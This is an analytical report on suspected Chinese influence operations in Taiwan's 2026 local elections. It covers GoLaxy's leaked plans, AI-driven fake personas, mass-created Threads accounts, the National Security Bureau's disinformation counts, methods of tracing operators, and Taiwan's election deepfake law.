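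The prompt did not mention a particular group within Taiwan, such as farmers or first-time voters. One leftover line also cannot show how many of the farm's articles came from AI, because deleting the prompt removes this evidence.

An influence operation can use accurate articles to attract readers. Wang told Chew that content farms based in China post about topics such as health on normal days and then "suddenly talk about Chinese narratives when needed". He and his colleagues saw similar shifts in subject and tone just before the 2022 and 2024 elections.

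### Building and running the accounts

GoLaxy's pitch described hundreds of automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, which staff would direct from one control panel to post, comment and repost. GoLaxy also admitted in the documents that creating convincing accounts in large numbers, without the platforms noticing, remained a bottleneck. This admission is more believable than the company's boasts because it did nothing to help sell the product.

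Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran. GoLaxy engineers, whose names and photographs appear elsewhere in the documents, had followed or befriended two of the accounts. This is good evidence that the company operated fake accounts, but not that it operated hundreds.

Researchers differ on what GoLaxy had achieved with its accounts. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says the company had "apparently deployed" sophisticated AI propaganda campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Ohlberg reports in her study that the accounts in the company's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. In her view, fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing, and human operators with digital management tools did most of the industry's work.

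The published details about Taiwan fit Ohlberg's description better. The AI Incident Database's summary of the reporting lists purportedly fake Facebook accounts that praised China's Covid policy in 2022 and 2023. The entry for Taiwan's January 2024 election instead covers messages that GoLaxy reportedly recommended to a client to weaken the DPP. Recommending messages is part of an influence operation, but it does not show that anyone posted them, let alone that AI agents did.

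An older system called "Army Dog", made by another Beijing company, lets a manager assign tasks to paid or volunteer commenters, hand out talking points, time their comments and check their work. On Chinese platforms, censors give these commenters a great advantage because they can delete whatever the commenters fail to drown out, but in Taiwan the commenters have to compete with everyone else. Ohlberg suspects that products designed for the domestic market may work less well abroad for reasons like this.

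#### A network that bought its audience

Meta described a network of the older, manual kind in March 2026. According to Jao, it originated in China and used several Facebook pages to promote Beijing's views and criticise Taiwan's ruling party. Its operators routed their connections through Taiwan to make the accounts look local. They posed as legitimate advertisers and spent about $15,000 on ads, paying in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and New Taiwan dollars. Meta shut the network down.

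The published account shows no clear use of AI. People seem to have coordinated the pages by hand, so the case supports the DPP's claim that Chinese operators pose as Taiwanese, but not its claim that AI helps them do it. It also shows a simple way around GoLaxy's bottleneck, since a page with no followers can pay Facebook to show its posts to people. Facebook has long let advertisers choose an audience by place or interest, which is a modest version of "precise targeting". Jao does not report whom the network aimed its advertisements at.

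#### Pages that wait for an election

Operators who don't want to pay can build an audience slowly. According to Chew, Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist at Taiwan's Soochow University, told a forum on 28 October that fan pages for sports, films and other hobbies appear about six months before an election, and their operators slip in political messages as the vote approaches.

The pattern makes early detection difficult, because a page about baseball looks the same whether or not its owner plans to use it to influence the November elections. On 15 June, a flood of outdated news posts appeared on Facebook. A cybersecurity expert, who asked to remain anonymous, suspected a Chinese test run meant to build networks for the local elections, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026). Posting old news is also an easy way to collect clicks for advertising,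 so although the date fits Chen's description, the posts alone are not enough to establish their purpose.

### Measuring the reaction

GoLaxy did some of the measuring that the DPP placed at the back end of the supply chain it described. The company's files include a weekly report on Taiwanese public opinion covering 25 November to 1 December 2023, about six weeks before the presidential election. GoLaxy tracked 634,448 posts and replies that week, or about 90,000 a day.

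The report compared the three presidential campaigns' narratives. It noted when media attention jumped for Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party and for the KMT's candidates, Hou You-yi and his running mate, Jaw Shaw-kang. It examined how the DPP shaped opinion through the debate over a trade agreement with China. It also tracked attacks on Jaw and Ko's running mate, Cynthia Wu, and the two candidates' replies, and tried to judge how these exchanges had swayed voters.

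The documents provide better evidence of a working capability for this stage than for the other three, because the report is a finished product rather than a promise. This stage also looks the most like ordinary business, since a polling firm in Taipei could have sold the same report to any of the three campaigns. The work becomes interference when somebody uses it to choose the next covert message. The advice against the DPP that GoLaxy reportedly gave in the following weeks is a step in that direction. It is not publicly known whether the client took the advice.

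AI may also make reactions to posts a less reliable measure of an operation's influence. According to Ohlberg, GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that automatically produce comments, reposts and likes. An analyst who counts reactions may therefore be counting those from the operation's own accounts or a rival contractor's. The numbers would look good to the client but be little evidence of how Taiwanese voters responded. Even real reactions are a poor guide to persuasion, since people share posts they already agree with and comment on posts that annoy them.

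### AI personas in October and November 2026

Four days before the vote, The New York Times reported that AI-driven fake personas were active in the Taiwanese campaign. The Portuguese version of the article, *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026), describes accounts that began with posts about food, animals and celebrities, and with sexually suggestive images. Groups aligned with the Chinese government are believed to control them. The research came from Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab, the two institutions that had worked on the GoLaxy documents.

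The researchers used a Vanderbilt tool that looks for differences in language patterns, tone and word choice between people and automated accounts. According to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), in October and November they found conventional fake accounts, AI-driven accounts, and hybrids they called "cyberborgs", in which a human operator wrote the content and AI supplied the pictures. Some accounts posted during business hours, which suggested that people were managing them.

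Some of the accounts openly accused the DPP of corruption and bad government. Others appeared to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's messages. Some accounts had posted provocative AI-generated images on Instagram for months before gradually introducing politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Benson remarked on the patience this required.

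AI makes it easier to keep up a fake persona. A human operator posing as an attractive young woman for six months needs a steady supply of pictures of the same person, and stolen photographs can lead a suspicious reader to the woman pictured. An image generator can create a new face and keep it consistent across pictures. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, calls attractive women a longstanding feature of Chinese influence operations, though, and it thought that one set of accounts posing as such women was being prepared for the November elections. During the 2025 recall votes, Doublethink Lab found 91 posts by 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women.

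The language tool can indicate that software probably wrote a post, but it cannot identify who owns the account. By late 2026, many real people use chatbots to draft or polish their posts, so AI-written text alone does not show that an account is part of an operation. A change of subject over several months and links to pro-China accounts are harder to explain innocently, especially when many accounts show the same pattern. These signs are stronger evidence of coordination than of any particular Chinese organisation's involvement.

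#### How the personas relate to GoLaxy

The discovery that GoLaxy was developing AI tools for disinformation led the Vanderbilt team to start looking for such campaigns. That is the only firm connection between the documents and the 2026 personas. The research summary does not attribute the personas to GoLaxy, and the same team's work on both is not evidence that GoLaxy ran them.

The 2026 personas, invented characters that sounded Taiwanese, resemble the virtual characters GoLaxy wanted to build, which would chat with chosen audiences in their own idiom. But any firm in this business would try to build friendly fake people, and romance scammers build them too. A more distinctive part of GoLaxy's plans was hyper-targeted messaging, in which AI produces large volumes of content for people with specific viewpoints. The researchers who examined the 2026 campaign did not establish that anyone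 was doing this.

This result is a reason to doubt that such targeting was widespread, but it cannot rule it out. Researchers can easily collect public posts on Threads, but not messages sent privately to a few hundred people. Each recipient sees only their own version, so nobody notices that the neighbours got a different one. The documents show that GoLaxy intended to target people in this way and had gathered some of the data, and the personas show that somebody used AI to disguise accounts in the 2026 campaign. No published evidence yet connects the two into the complete system that the DPP described.

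### The Threads accounts that Taiwan reported to Meta

Threads matters more in Taiwan than almost anywhere else, and by April 2025 the island accounted for nearly a quarter of the platform's worldwide web traffic. In the weeks before the vote, Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as suspected parts of a Chinese influence campaign. Reuters published the story on 20 November, based on interviews with officials and internal government reports, and AsiaOne republished it in full as *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026).

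Almost all of the accounts were less than four months old. One government report analysed 2,400 of them and found 27 clusters, averaging almost 90 accounts each, in which accounts had similar Chinese names but different numbers. This is strong evidence that somebody created them in batches. About 74 per cent listed China as their location, 25 per cent listed none, and 1 per cent listed Russia. The report concluded that operators in China or Russia had created the accounts in bulk, "likely with the aim of influencing Taiwan's 2026 local elections".

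The evidence supports the first part of that conclusion much better than the second. People create accounts in bulk for many reasons, including fraud, advertising and resale. Names, dates and locations can show that accounts were mass-produced, but only their posts can show an interest in elections. The evidence about Russia is also thin. It concerns about two dozen accounts, one per cent of the 2,400, but a SETN headline on 17 November named China and Russia together as the source of more than 2,000.

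A security official told Reuters that the accounts often looked at first like ordinary Taiwanese users with everyday interests such as fortune-telling. Then one day they criticised the government, attacked candidates, and said they were disappointed with the ruling party and would not vote. SETN, also citing security officials, reported that some accounts posed as DPP supporters or fortune-tellers, that their long political texts echoed Beijing's official line, and that the posts seemed to follow a schedule. The posts' themes included giving up on voting, online trolls who were owed money, and tarot predictions, which fact-checkers cannot disprove until the votes are counted.

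A Meta spokesperson, however, said that none of the "low-quality fake accounts" had posted about the election and that most had no followers. The spokesperson also said that Meta had removed the accounts, and that its systems had already disabled many of them before Taiwan's report.

The officials and Meta were more likely describing different groups of accounts than disagreeing about the same ones. If they meant the same accounts, one side was wrong, since it is hard to see how a post about refusing to vote could fall outside "election-related topics". The officials may have been thinking of a few active accounts but reported every account with a similar name, most of which had never posted anything political. Meta, looking at the full list, would have seen mostly empty accounts. This would also explain why officials could give vivid examples while the average account had no audience.

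Taiwan's government and Meta both have a stake in the dispute. The government had spent months warning of such a campaign, and Meta does not want Threads to be seen as a place where Chinese operators thrive. Meta has taken down the accounts, which protected voters from whatever the accounts might have done next but made the dispute harder to resolve, because an independent researcher would want to read the posts. Taiwanese officials confirmed only that some of the accounts were gone.

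Meta's description does not fit everything on the platform. On 4 December, six days after the vote, *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported that Doublethink Lab had identified suspected China-linked accounts that mostly criticised the DPP. Posts from 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views. That averages more than 250,000 views per account, a large audience for a local election, though one person can account for many views. The group itself describes the link to China as "suspected". The size of a network is still a poor measure of its importance, because 100 accounts like these have far more reach than 2,700 that nobody follows.

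The government gave Meta a second list, of about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. An internal report counted 2.35 million interactions with the videos, such as comments and shares, or roughly 1,100 per video. Most of the videos attacked DPP politicians and policies, and some accused Puma Shen of bullying other students at school, which he denied. Meta's remark about accounts with no election posts is very unlikely to have referred to these accounts.

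One of the security officials told Reuters that the accounts did not necessarily promote particular candidates. The official thought they were meant to turn people against one another and make them too disgusted with democracy to vote. If so, the usual method of asking which candidate benefits from a post will often give the wrong answer.

### Two posters from October

In mid-October, posters praising Shen spread across Facebook fan pages. Their slogans included "Yang wave unleashes its power!", a pun on his Chinese name, Shen Pao-yang, and on his rising popularity in Taipei. Hou Han-ting, a city councillor from the small New Party, replied that the power came from New Taiwan dollars and online trolls, implying that Shen's campaign had paid for the praise.

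It may have, but the posters would look the same if enthusiastic supporters had made them without pay, or if the page owners were using a popular subject to get clicks. Chew raises a less obvious possibility, called "fake support". Someone hostile to Shen, in Taiwan or in China, could praise him so clumsily and in so many places that voters conclude he is buying his popularity. Hou's comment would then be the reaction that person wanted, even though Hou had no part in the scheme.

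The second case concerned Shen's opponent, the KMT mayor Chiang Wan-an. A fake film poster showed Chiang as a hero with a gun, eliminating "three evils": Shen and two candidates in other Taipei races, one from the DPP and one from the Social Democratic Party. On 28 October Chiang's campaign office said it had not made or released the poster, and it reported the matter to the police.

The poster appeared to support Chiang, but it made him look like a man who jokes about shooting his rivals, and his campaign disowned it. A supporter with poor judgement might have made it as a joke, an opponent might have made it to embarrass him, or a foreign operator might have made it to anger both camps. The campaign's denial does not settle who was responsible, because a campaign that had made the poster would probably have denied it too. The police report is slightly stronger evidence, since someone with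 something to hide would be taking a risk by asking investigators to look for the source.

In both cases, it would help to know who ran the pages, who paid for them, and whether the same people posted praise for one candidate and abuse of another. The pictures don't show this. Knowing that AI made them would not help much either, because by 2026 a teenage fan, an advertising agency and a Chinese contractor could all use the same image generator.

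Real popularity draws the same suspicion. During the campaign, posts on Shen's Threads account passed 100 million views, and his following reached 830,000. According to SETN's *沈伯洋Threads流量破億挨酸！國民黨前發言人1圖反酸藍營* (2026), Chiang mocked him as an expert in cognitive warfare and questioned whether the figures were plausible. Shen replied that cognitive warfare is something countries wage on each other. Hsiao Ching-yen, a former KMT spokesman, then posted the figures of Hsu Chiao-hsin, a KMT politician whose view count had also passed 100 million, and asked whether those views also came from trolls.

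## How officials detect foreign campaigns and trace who runs them

Chiang could question Shen's view counts in public, but he couldn't access the account data that would have settled the matter. Two public bodies try to obtain such data. The Criminal Investigation Bureau starts from a single post that may have broken the law and looks for the person behind it, while the NSB searches whole platforms for foreign campaigns. Police had 251 election cases by mid-November, 中央社 reported, and the NSB had counted more than 2.5 million messages by the end of September. The agencies count very different things, and the NSB's figure is much harder to interpret.

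### What the National Security Bureau watches

The NSB opened an office for cyberspace security in 2015. In April 2018, seven months before that year's local elections, it added a team to collect "disputed messages" that might give early warning of a security threat. This history comes from a 2020 study by the Control Yuan, the government branch that investigates other public bodies.

The bureau follows Chinese state media, content farms, suspicious accounts and online forums. It believes campaigns often start with a story in an official Chinese outlet, which troll accounts and public relations firms then spread among Taiwanese users. In January 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026), the bureau accused Haixunshe, Haimai and Huya of building fake news websites, and Wubianjie Group of running content farms through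 Facebook fan pages. "Wubianjie" means "borderless", so this is presumably the firm with ties to some of the "noxparable" accounts. The bureau also said the instructions came from two Chinese state bodies, the Central Publicity Department and the Ministry of Public Security. In Focus Taiwan's account, it offered no contract or written order as proof.

The bureau's last major report to the legislature before the vote came in October. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026), a Reuters story, the bureau counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false messages from China from January to September, up about 48 per cent from 1.69 million a year earlier. The messages dealt with energy, food security, defence policy, and the platforms and images of particular candidates. The bureau added that China was using AI to gather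 news, candidates' policies and polling data, much as the DPP had described in August.

The total covers far more than AI-made material. In April, the Taipei Times summarised an earlier NSB report as if generative AI had produced all 860,000 messages counted by then. That is implausible because the collection includes articles from Chinese state media.

### Six suspected methods

Tsai Ming-yen, the bureau's director-general, described six suspected methods of interference in remarks reported on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Warns of Suspected Election Interference Ahead of Nov. 28 Vote* (2026) lists them:

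- *Illegal funding* for chosen candidates or political groups.
- *Trips to China* for supporters of chosen candidates and for people who organise campaigns.
- *Discounted return flights* for selected Taiwanese living in China, who have to come home to vote.
- *False or controversial material* online.
- *Illegal betting pools.* A gambler with money on a candidate has a reason to vote for that candidate and to talk relatives into doing the same.
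- *Cyber intrusions* to steal intelligence about the election.

AI is central only to the online material, though it could also help hackers. The other methods mostly involve money and travel, and the NSB had more to give prosecutors on those. Tsai said the bureau had about 100 suspected cases and wanted to refer them before the vote, according to 三立新聞網's *曝中共介選6大態樣！*. For the 2024 presidential election, prosecutors recorded 115 cases of alleged foreign interference, Taipei Times reported, including borough wardens who recruited residents for trips paid for by the Chinese government. Such trips leave tickets, bank transfers and witnesses, while an anonymous post may leave nothing that a court could use.

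### What the 2.5 million figure counts

The Chinese term for the messages, 爭議訊息, means "disputed" or "controversial" messages. Taipei Times has variously translated it as "disputed messages", "controversial information" and "disinformation", but only the last implies that the messages are false. A post arguing that Taiwan should buy fewer American weapons, for example, is controversial, but a fact-checker could not call it false. The bureau's total of 2.5 million is therefore a count of disputed messages, not necessarily false ones.

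It is also unclear what the bureau counts as one message. If a thousand accounts share one video, the bureau might count one message or a thousand. AI makes this choice more important, because an operator can now use software to reword one claim a thousand times, and a program that removes exact duplicates would keep every version.

The bureau attributed an average of more than 9,000 messages a day to China, far too many for analysts to trace one by one. It must have sorted most of them in bulk, by account, website or wording. This method can work well, but wrongly linking one busy account to China would add all of its posts to the total.

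Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense separates coordinated talk from the total in its slides on Chinese cognitive warfare in 2024. The slides cover five topics, such as scepticism about the United States and attacks on the government, and the ministry classed about 19 to 31 per cent of the talk on each as coordinated. The ministry and the NSB may collect quite different material, so these shares can't simply be applied to the 2.5 million. But they show that counting all the talk on a topic gives a much larger figure than counting only the coordinated part.

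#### When the increase happened

The NSB has published enough totals to give a rough idea of the pace.

| Period | Messages counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January to early April 2025 | 510,000 | Taipei Times |
| January to September 2025 | over 1.69 million | AsiaOne |
| All of 2025 | over 2.314 million | Taipei Times |
| January to early April 2026 | 860,000 | Taipei Times |
| January to September 2026 | over 2.5 million | AsiaOne |

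By early April 2026 the count was 69 per cent higher than a year earlier. If the April figure covers roughly the first quarter, the bureau found about 290,000 messages a month in that quarter and about 270,000 a month over the next six months, so the monthly rate stayed more or less level as the election approached.

The flat total fits better with a lasting increase in Chinese activity, or with a harder search by the bureau, than with a campaign that builds up towards polling day. If the bureau did search harder, the task force it set up for the elections early in the year may be the reason. The subjects may still have shifted towards candidates, and the count stops two months before the vote, so it would miss a late surge.

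Facebook's share of the messages rose to almost 70 per cent and Threads' share doubled, according to SETN. Chinese operators may have moved to the platforms Taiwanese voters were using, but better monitoring of those two platforms by the bureau could also explain the change.

Some of the bureau's other figures are difficult to reconcile. In October 2025 it reported more than 10,000 abnormal accounts and over 1.5 million pieces of disinformation, according to The Record's *Taiwan reports surge in Chinese cyber activity and disinformation efforts*. Its disinformation total for the first nine months of that year is now 1.69 million, perhaps only because the earlier count stopped sooner. It is harder to explain why, three months later, the bureau reported over 45,000 fake accounts for 2025, more than four times the October figure. Either it found many more accounts late in the year or "fake"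 and "abnormal" are different categories.

None of these totals measures how many people saw the messages, and AI has made it very easy to produce messages that nobody reads. The bureau seems to act on only a small part of what it collects. In 2024 it counted 2.159 million messages and passed 3,900 cases of disinformation to other government agencies, Taipei Times reported. That is about one case for every 550 messages, although a case may well contain more than one message.

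#### Who can check the figure

Lawmakers on the Foreign Affairs and National Defense Committee receive the bureau's reports and can question its director-general. The Control Yuan can investigate how the bureau works, as it did in 2020. But to check the count, someone outside the government would have to read the messages and apply the bureau's rules to them.

The closest thing to an outside check in 2026 came from Meta, which looked at the Threads accounts officials had reported and described them as mostly empty. The bureau could arrange a better check fairly easily by giving independent researchers a random sample of a few hundred messages, along with its reasons for linking each to China. The posts were public when the bureau collected them, so it would need to withhold only the cases that relied on secret sources. A few hundred messages would be enough for a decent estimate of how many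 were false and how many had a convincing link to China.

Without such a check, the 48 per cent rise is reasonable evidence that the bureau found more material that met its criteria. It is weaker evidence that China sent more material, and almost no evidence that more voters believed it.

### Cyberattacks are a separate count

The bureau's cyberattack figures, which often appear next to the message counts, are larger still. In 2025 it recorded an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike* puts the year's total at 960,620,609 across nine sectors, including energy, hospitals, water, finance and government agencies. The bureau did not say how many attempts succeeded, according to Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan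 in 2025* (2026). An attempt can be as minor as a program testing whether a server has a known weakness, and one program can test thousands of servers in an hour.

Attacks on the Government Service Network averaged 2.58 million a day from January to September 2026. This isn't directly comparable with the 2025 average of 2.63 million, which covers nine sectors, including government agencies. The Record gives a closer comparison, an average of 2.8 million intrusions a day on government networks in 2025. On that basis, attacks on the government fell by about 8 per cent in the election year. Even this comparison is shaky, because the 2025 figure for government networks is higher than the one for all nine sectors, so the bureau can't have counted both in the same way over the same period.

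Attempts against the government network averaged about 1.9 million a day in the first quarter, then rose to 6 million a day in July before falling to 3.4 million in August. The bureau wrote that it could not rule out advance intelligence-gathering for the elections. This is a weak claim, because a count of attempts could hardly rule it out. Evidence that the attackers had stolen a voter list or a campaign's emails would point to the election much more directly than July's increase does.

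The cyberattack counts contain no evidence of such a theft. Radio Free Asia noted that they do not show AI-enabled election interference, though Lee, the researcher on Chinese hybrid warfare, thought they supported the government's broader case that China is putting Taiwan under sustained pressure.

### Dates, hours and shared material

Doublethink Lab, which studied the 2024 campaign, warned that AI-generated material does not reveal who made it. Investigators have to look at how accounts connect and behave, and whether they have ties to Chinese state media or other known actors. Some of these clues are publicly visible online.

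Account creation dates are among the easiest clues to collect, and a cluster of recent dates added to the suspicion about the Threads accounts. But real people also join a platform during an exciting campaign, and a search for new accounts will miss operators who planned ahead and bought old ones.

Taipei and Beijing share a time zone, so posting hours can't show which of them an account is run from, but public holidays might. Chinese offices close for the first week of October, when most Taiwanese are at work. A group of accounts that went quiet that week and posted busily on Taiwan's national day, 10 October, would match China's holiday schedule. Scheduling software and AI can hide this pattern. Doublethink Lab found that generative AI was already helping fake accounts vary their posts and timetables in 2024.

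Shared material can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. If forty accounts publish the same unlisted video within two minutes, they probably got it from a common source, whereas over two days they may just have seen it and liked it. The first account to post the video is also closer to its maker than the accounts that copied it. But deleted posts make the order hard to reconstruct, and the video may have passed through private chat groups before anyone posted it publicly.

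### Language, and why AI weakens it as a clue

AI can remove slips, such as the simplified characters in the "noxparable" accounts' posts, before anyone sees them. Radio Free Asia reports that AI could also let operators imitate Taiwanese expressions and discuss local issues.

Language can also cast suspicion on innocent users. A student in Taichung who polishes a post with a Chinese-made chatbot may publish mainland vocabulary without noticing. As more people write this way, such false leads will become more common and professional operatives will become harder to spot. Mistakes in posts from before these tools were common are stronger evidence than mistakes in newer ones.

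Some researchers compare arguments instead of words. Taiwan AI Labs, a research group, found that troll accounts pushed stories very similar to those in the People's Daily, Xinhua and other Chinese state media. Its founder, Ethan Tu, concluded that this fitted how autocratic countries interfere in elections. Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, reported his findings but noted no direct evidence that China was behind all of the troll groups.

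Similar arguments can also start in Taiwan. Reuters and the Taipei research group IORG found that Chinese state media increasingly amplify Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and politicians linked to the KMT. If Chinese television repeats a Taiwanese YouTuber's attack on the government's energy policy, a later comparison will find a close match even though the YouTuber did not copy Beijing. To use the similarity as evidence, an investigator needs to know who made the argument first, and ideally to find an account that repeated a Chinese talking point before anyone in Taiwan had used it.

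### Payments

Payment records can reveal who is behind a campaign, which the other clues seldom do. Meta had such records for the Facebook pages it shut down in March because their operators had bought advertisements. Outside researchers rarely see this evidence, since platforms and banks hold it and usually share it only with investigators who have legal authority or in summaries they write themselves.

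A payment in yuan doesn't prove that a campaign is foreign, since many Taiwanese companies do business in yuan. The person who paid may also be a go-between. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice has described how Beijing could send money to favoured candidates through Taiwanese businesspeople in China, charities run by Taiwanese temples, or virtual currency. In those cases the last payment comes from a Taiwanese donor and looks domestic. An investigator who traces the money no further will blame a local person for a foreign operation. But assuming that every Taiwanese businessperson in China is a front would lead investigators to mistake domestic payments for foreign ones. Even a payment from a Chinese marketing firm doesn't show who hired the firm.

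### Internet addresses and the sexual-images case

Every device connects to a platform through an internet address, which the platform can record along with the time. To trace a post, police first ask the platform for the addresses the account used. Public registers show which company controls each address, and police then ask that company which customer was using it at the recorded time. If the company is a Taiwanese home broadband provider, this can lead police to a household fairly quickly, though not always to the person who wrote the post.

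A virtual private network, or VPN, interrupts the trace by sending the user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so the platform records that server's address instead of the user's. The address leads police to a data centre, often abroad, and they have to ask a foreign company for records that it may never have kept. Any records it did keep may lead only to another VPN.

During the 2026 campaign, social media accounts spread sexual images said to show a candidate. On 3 December, after the vote, Chiu Shao-chou, the head of Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, said that the addresses behind the accounts were in several places, including South Korea, India and Singapore. Whoever ran the accounts had used overseas data centres and VPNs to hide their identity, according to *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster.

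The addresses show only where the traffic left the VPN, so they don't establish that the images came from abroad. Commercial VPNs let a customer pick a country from a menu, so one person in Taipei or a team in China could have appeared in all three places in an afternoon. China blocks Facebook and Threads, and people there normally need a VPN or a similar tool to use them. A local enemy of the candidate would have wanted one to avoid the police. Because a VPN would be expected in either case, its use hardly helps to tell them apart.

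The published facts also don't establish that AI made the images. They could be deepfakes, or real pictures of the candidate or someone else. A forensic examination might settle that question without helping the police identify who posted them.

Investigators in such cases often depend on someone making a mistake, such as logging in once without a VPN, registering an account with a real phone number, or paying for a server with a traceable card. Earlier posts could also help if the same accounts had once promoted a business or argued with someone in the candidate's district. When Chiu spoke, prosecutors were still directing the investigation, and the police had not publicly named a suspect.

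## The law on election deepfakes: police examination and removal

Under Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act (the Election and Recall Act), a candidate who wants a fake of herself removed from the internet needs a police finding that it is fake, but she does not need to know who made it. The legislature passed the article on 26 May 2023, and the president signed it into law on 9 June, according to a guide for prosecutors from Taiwan's Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署), *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023). Three years later, the CEC had received no removal requests.

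### From the application to the fine

Article 51-3 lets candidates, people preparing to stand, officials facing a recall vote and the lead proposer of a recall apply for a police examination. The fake must be of the applicant's own voice or image and must have appeared on radio, television or the internet. A party cannot apply in its own name, and neither can an ordinary voter.

In an election, the right to apply runs from the day the authorities publish the election notice to the day before the vote. In 2026 the last day was Friday 27 November, so a candidate who discovered a fake on polling day could not use the procedure.

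The applicant fills in a form, pays a fee and asks the police for a forensic examination. The police must then decide whether the material meets the article's definition of a deepfake. The definition requires that someone used computer synthesis or another technological method to make up the person's words or actions, and that the result is convincing enough for others to mistake it for the truth. The article sets no time limit for the examination and leaves the procedure, the fees and the contents of the police finding to Interior Ministry rules.

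If the police find that the material is a deepfake, the candidate sends the finding to the broadcaster or platform with a written request, and sends a copy to the election commission in charge of the race. The CEC provides a form for this on its website, according to CNA's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). Prosecutors and police can explain the steps and point her to the form, but the law leaves the request to her.

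Within two days of receiving the request, a broadcaster must stop airing the material, and an online platform must remove it or restrict who can view it. Both must also keep a copy for six months, along with their usage logs and the details of anyone who commissioned the publication. If the case goes to court, they must keep these records until three months after the final judgment. Investigators need these records to trace an account, so a removal request can help them even if the fake has already caused harm.

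A platform or broadcaster that misses the deadline faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million. The election commission also orders it to comply by a new date and can fine it again each time it fails. The fine for not keeping the records is NT$200,000 to NT$2 million or twice the price of the advertisement. All of this depends on the police finding, so a platform that ignores a candidate's complaint has not broken Article 51-3 if the police have made no finding.

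### Prison terms under Article 104

Article 104 of the same act punishes anyone who spreads a rumour or false claim, in any medium, to get a candidate elected or defeated or to make a recall succeed or fail. The falsehood must be capable of harming the public or another person. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the offender spreads a deepfake of a candidate or of one of the main parties to a recall. If the offender acts for profit, the court can increase the sentence by up to half, to a maximum of ten and a half years for a deepfake, and can add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

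The Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署) explains that lawmakers set a higher maximum penalty for deepfakes because they thought them more harmful than ordinary rumours. In a deepfake the candidate herself seems to speak or act, whereas a rumour is a third person's account of what she did, and viewers have more trouble telling that a deepfake is false.

Prosecutors have to prove that the accused knew the claim was false. Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that the guide cites, a person lacks criminal intent if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion and wrongly believed the story. That protects many people who share a convincing fake. Prosecutors do not have to show that the fake changed any votes. Under a 2020 ruling, the danger of harm is enough, whether or not the targeted candidate lost.

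Article 104 also applies only once a person counts as a "candidate", and courts have disagreed about when that happens. In 2000 the Supreme Court counted only the official campaign period, which for the legislative election of January 2024 would have been ten days. Most courts now count from the day the candidate registers, partly so that smears in the weeks before the official campaign can be punished. Even on that reading, the fake recording of Ko Wen-je in August 2023 came too early, about three months before registration for the January 2024 elections opened on 20 November. Prosecutors would have had to use another law, such as the one on defamation.

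Article 104 is less useful against the foreign operators the DPP warned about, because a court in Taipei cannot easily imprison someone who works in an office in mainland China. The threat of prison is more credible against people in Taiwan who help them.

A conviction under Article 104 is also not a listed ground for annulling a winner's election, unlike vote-buying. A losing candidate could try to use a broader ground, which covers winners who obstruct a rival's campaign by force, threats or "other illegal means". A court would have to decide whether a deepfake counts as such obstruction.

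By 3 December 2026, police had sent prosecutors 188 election disinformation cases involving 249 people, according to Interior Ministry figures reported in 東森美洲電視's *查賄移送逾1712人！內政部點名2亂象擬修法* (2026). The total includes false claims of every kind, so it does not show how often police used the seven-year provision.

### Why nobody had requested a removal by May 2026

The CEC had received no requests as of May 2026. The figure became public because Eddy Yen-Ting Lin, who has criticised the law in Tech Policy Press, urged the commission's open data advisory group to disclose it. Lin takes this as evidence that the safeguards lawmakers added to protect free speech have made the law largely ineffective.

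The procedure went three years without a request, but candidates could use it only for short periods in that time, mainly before the January 2024 legislative election and the 2025 recall votes. Presidential candidates have a nearly identical procedure under a separate act. The 2026 vote was the first nine-in-one election since the law passed, and in May its notice was still months away. Still, Taiwan saw many political deepfakes in those years, and at least some probably appeared while the procedure was open.

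One reason for the lack of requests is that the law protects few people. Lai and Tsai were not standing in 2026, so they could not have used Article 51-3 against any of the "noxparable" videos, even though the clips could hurt every DPP candidate. The same limit applies to the longer prison term, so a deepfake of Lai made to defeat a DPP mayor would carry a maximum of five years instead of seven. The removal procedure also doesn't cover AI presenters who don't resemble a real person.

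Candidates also cannot ask the police for an examination under this law until the election notice is issued. Lin says that this typically happens 40 to 120 days before the vote, while foreign influence operations run all year. The makers of the "noxparable" videos had more than a year in which no candidate could have requested an examination. The rule gives forgers a reason to spread rumours before the notice.

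Under the definition, a fake must be convincing enough to mislead others, but the article does not say how many people it must mislead or how carefully they must be watching. A cloned voice with no picture could deceive almost anyone, while the clip of Lai in a McDonald's uniform would deceive few people, though it might deceive somebody scrolling past quickly. The police, not a court, make this judgement, which also gives them a say over political satire.

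Even if a candidate meets all of these conditions, the police may be unable to tell whether the video is fake. She then has no finding to attach to her request, and the platform has no legal duty to act.

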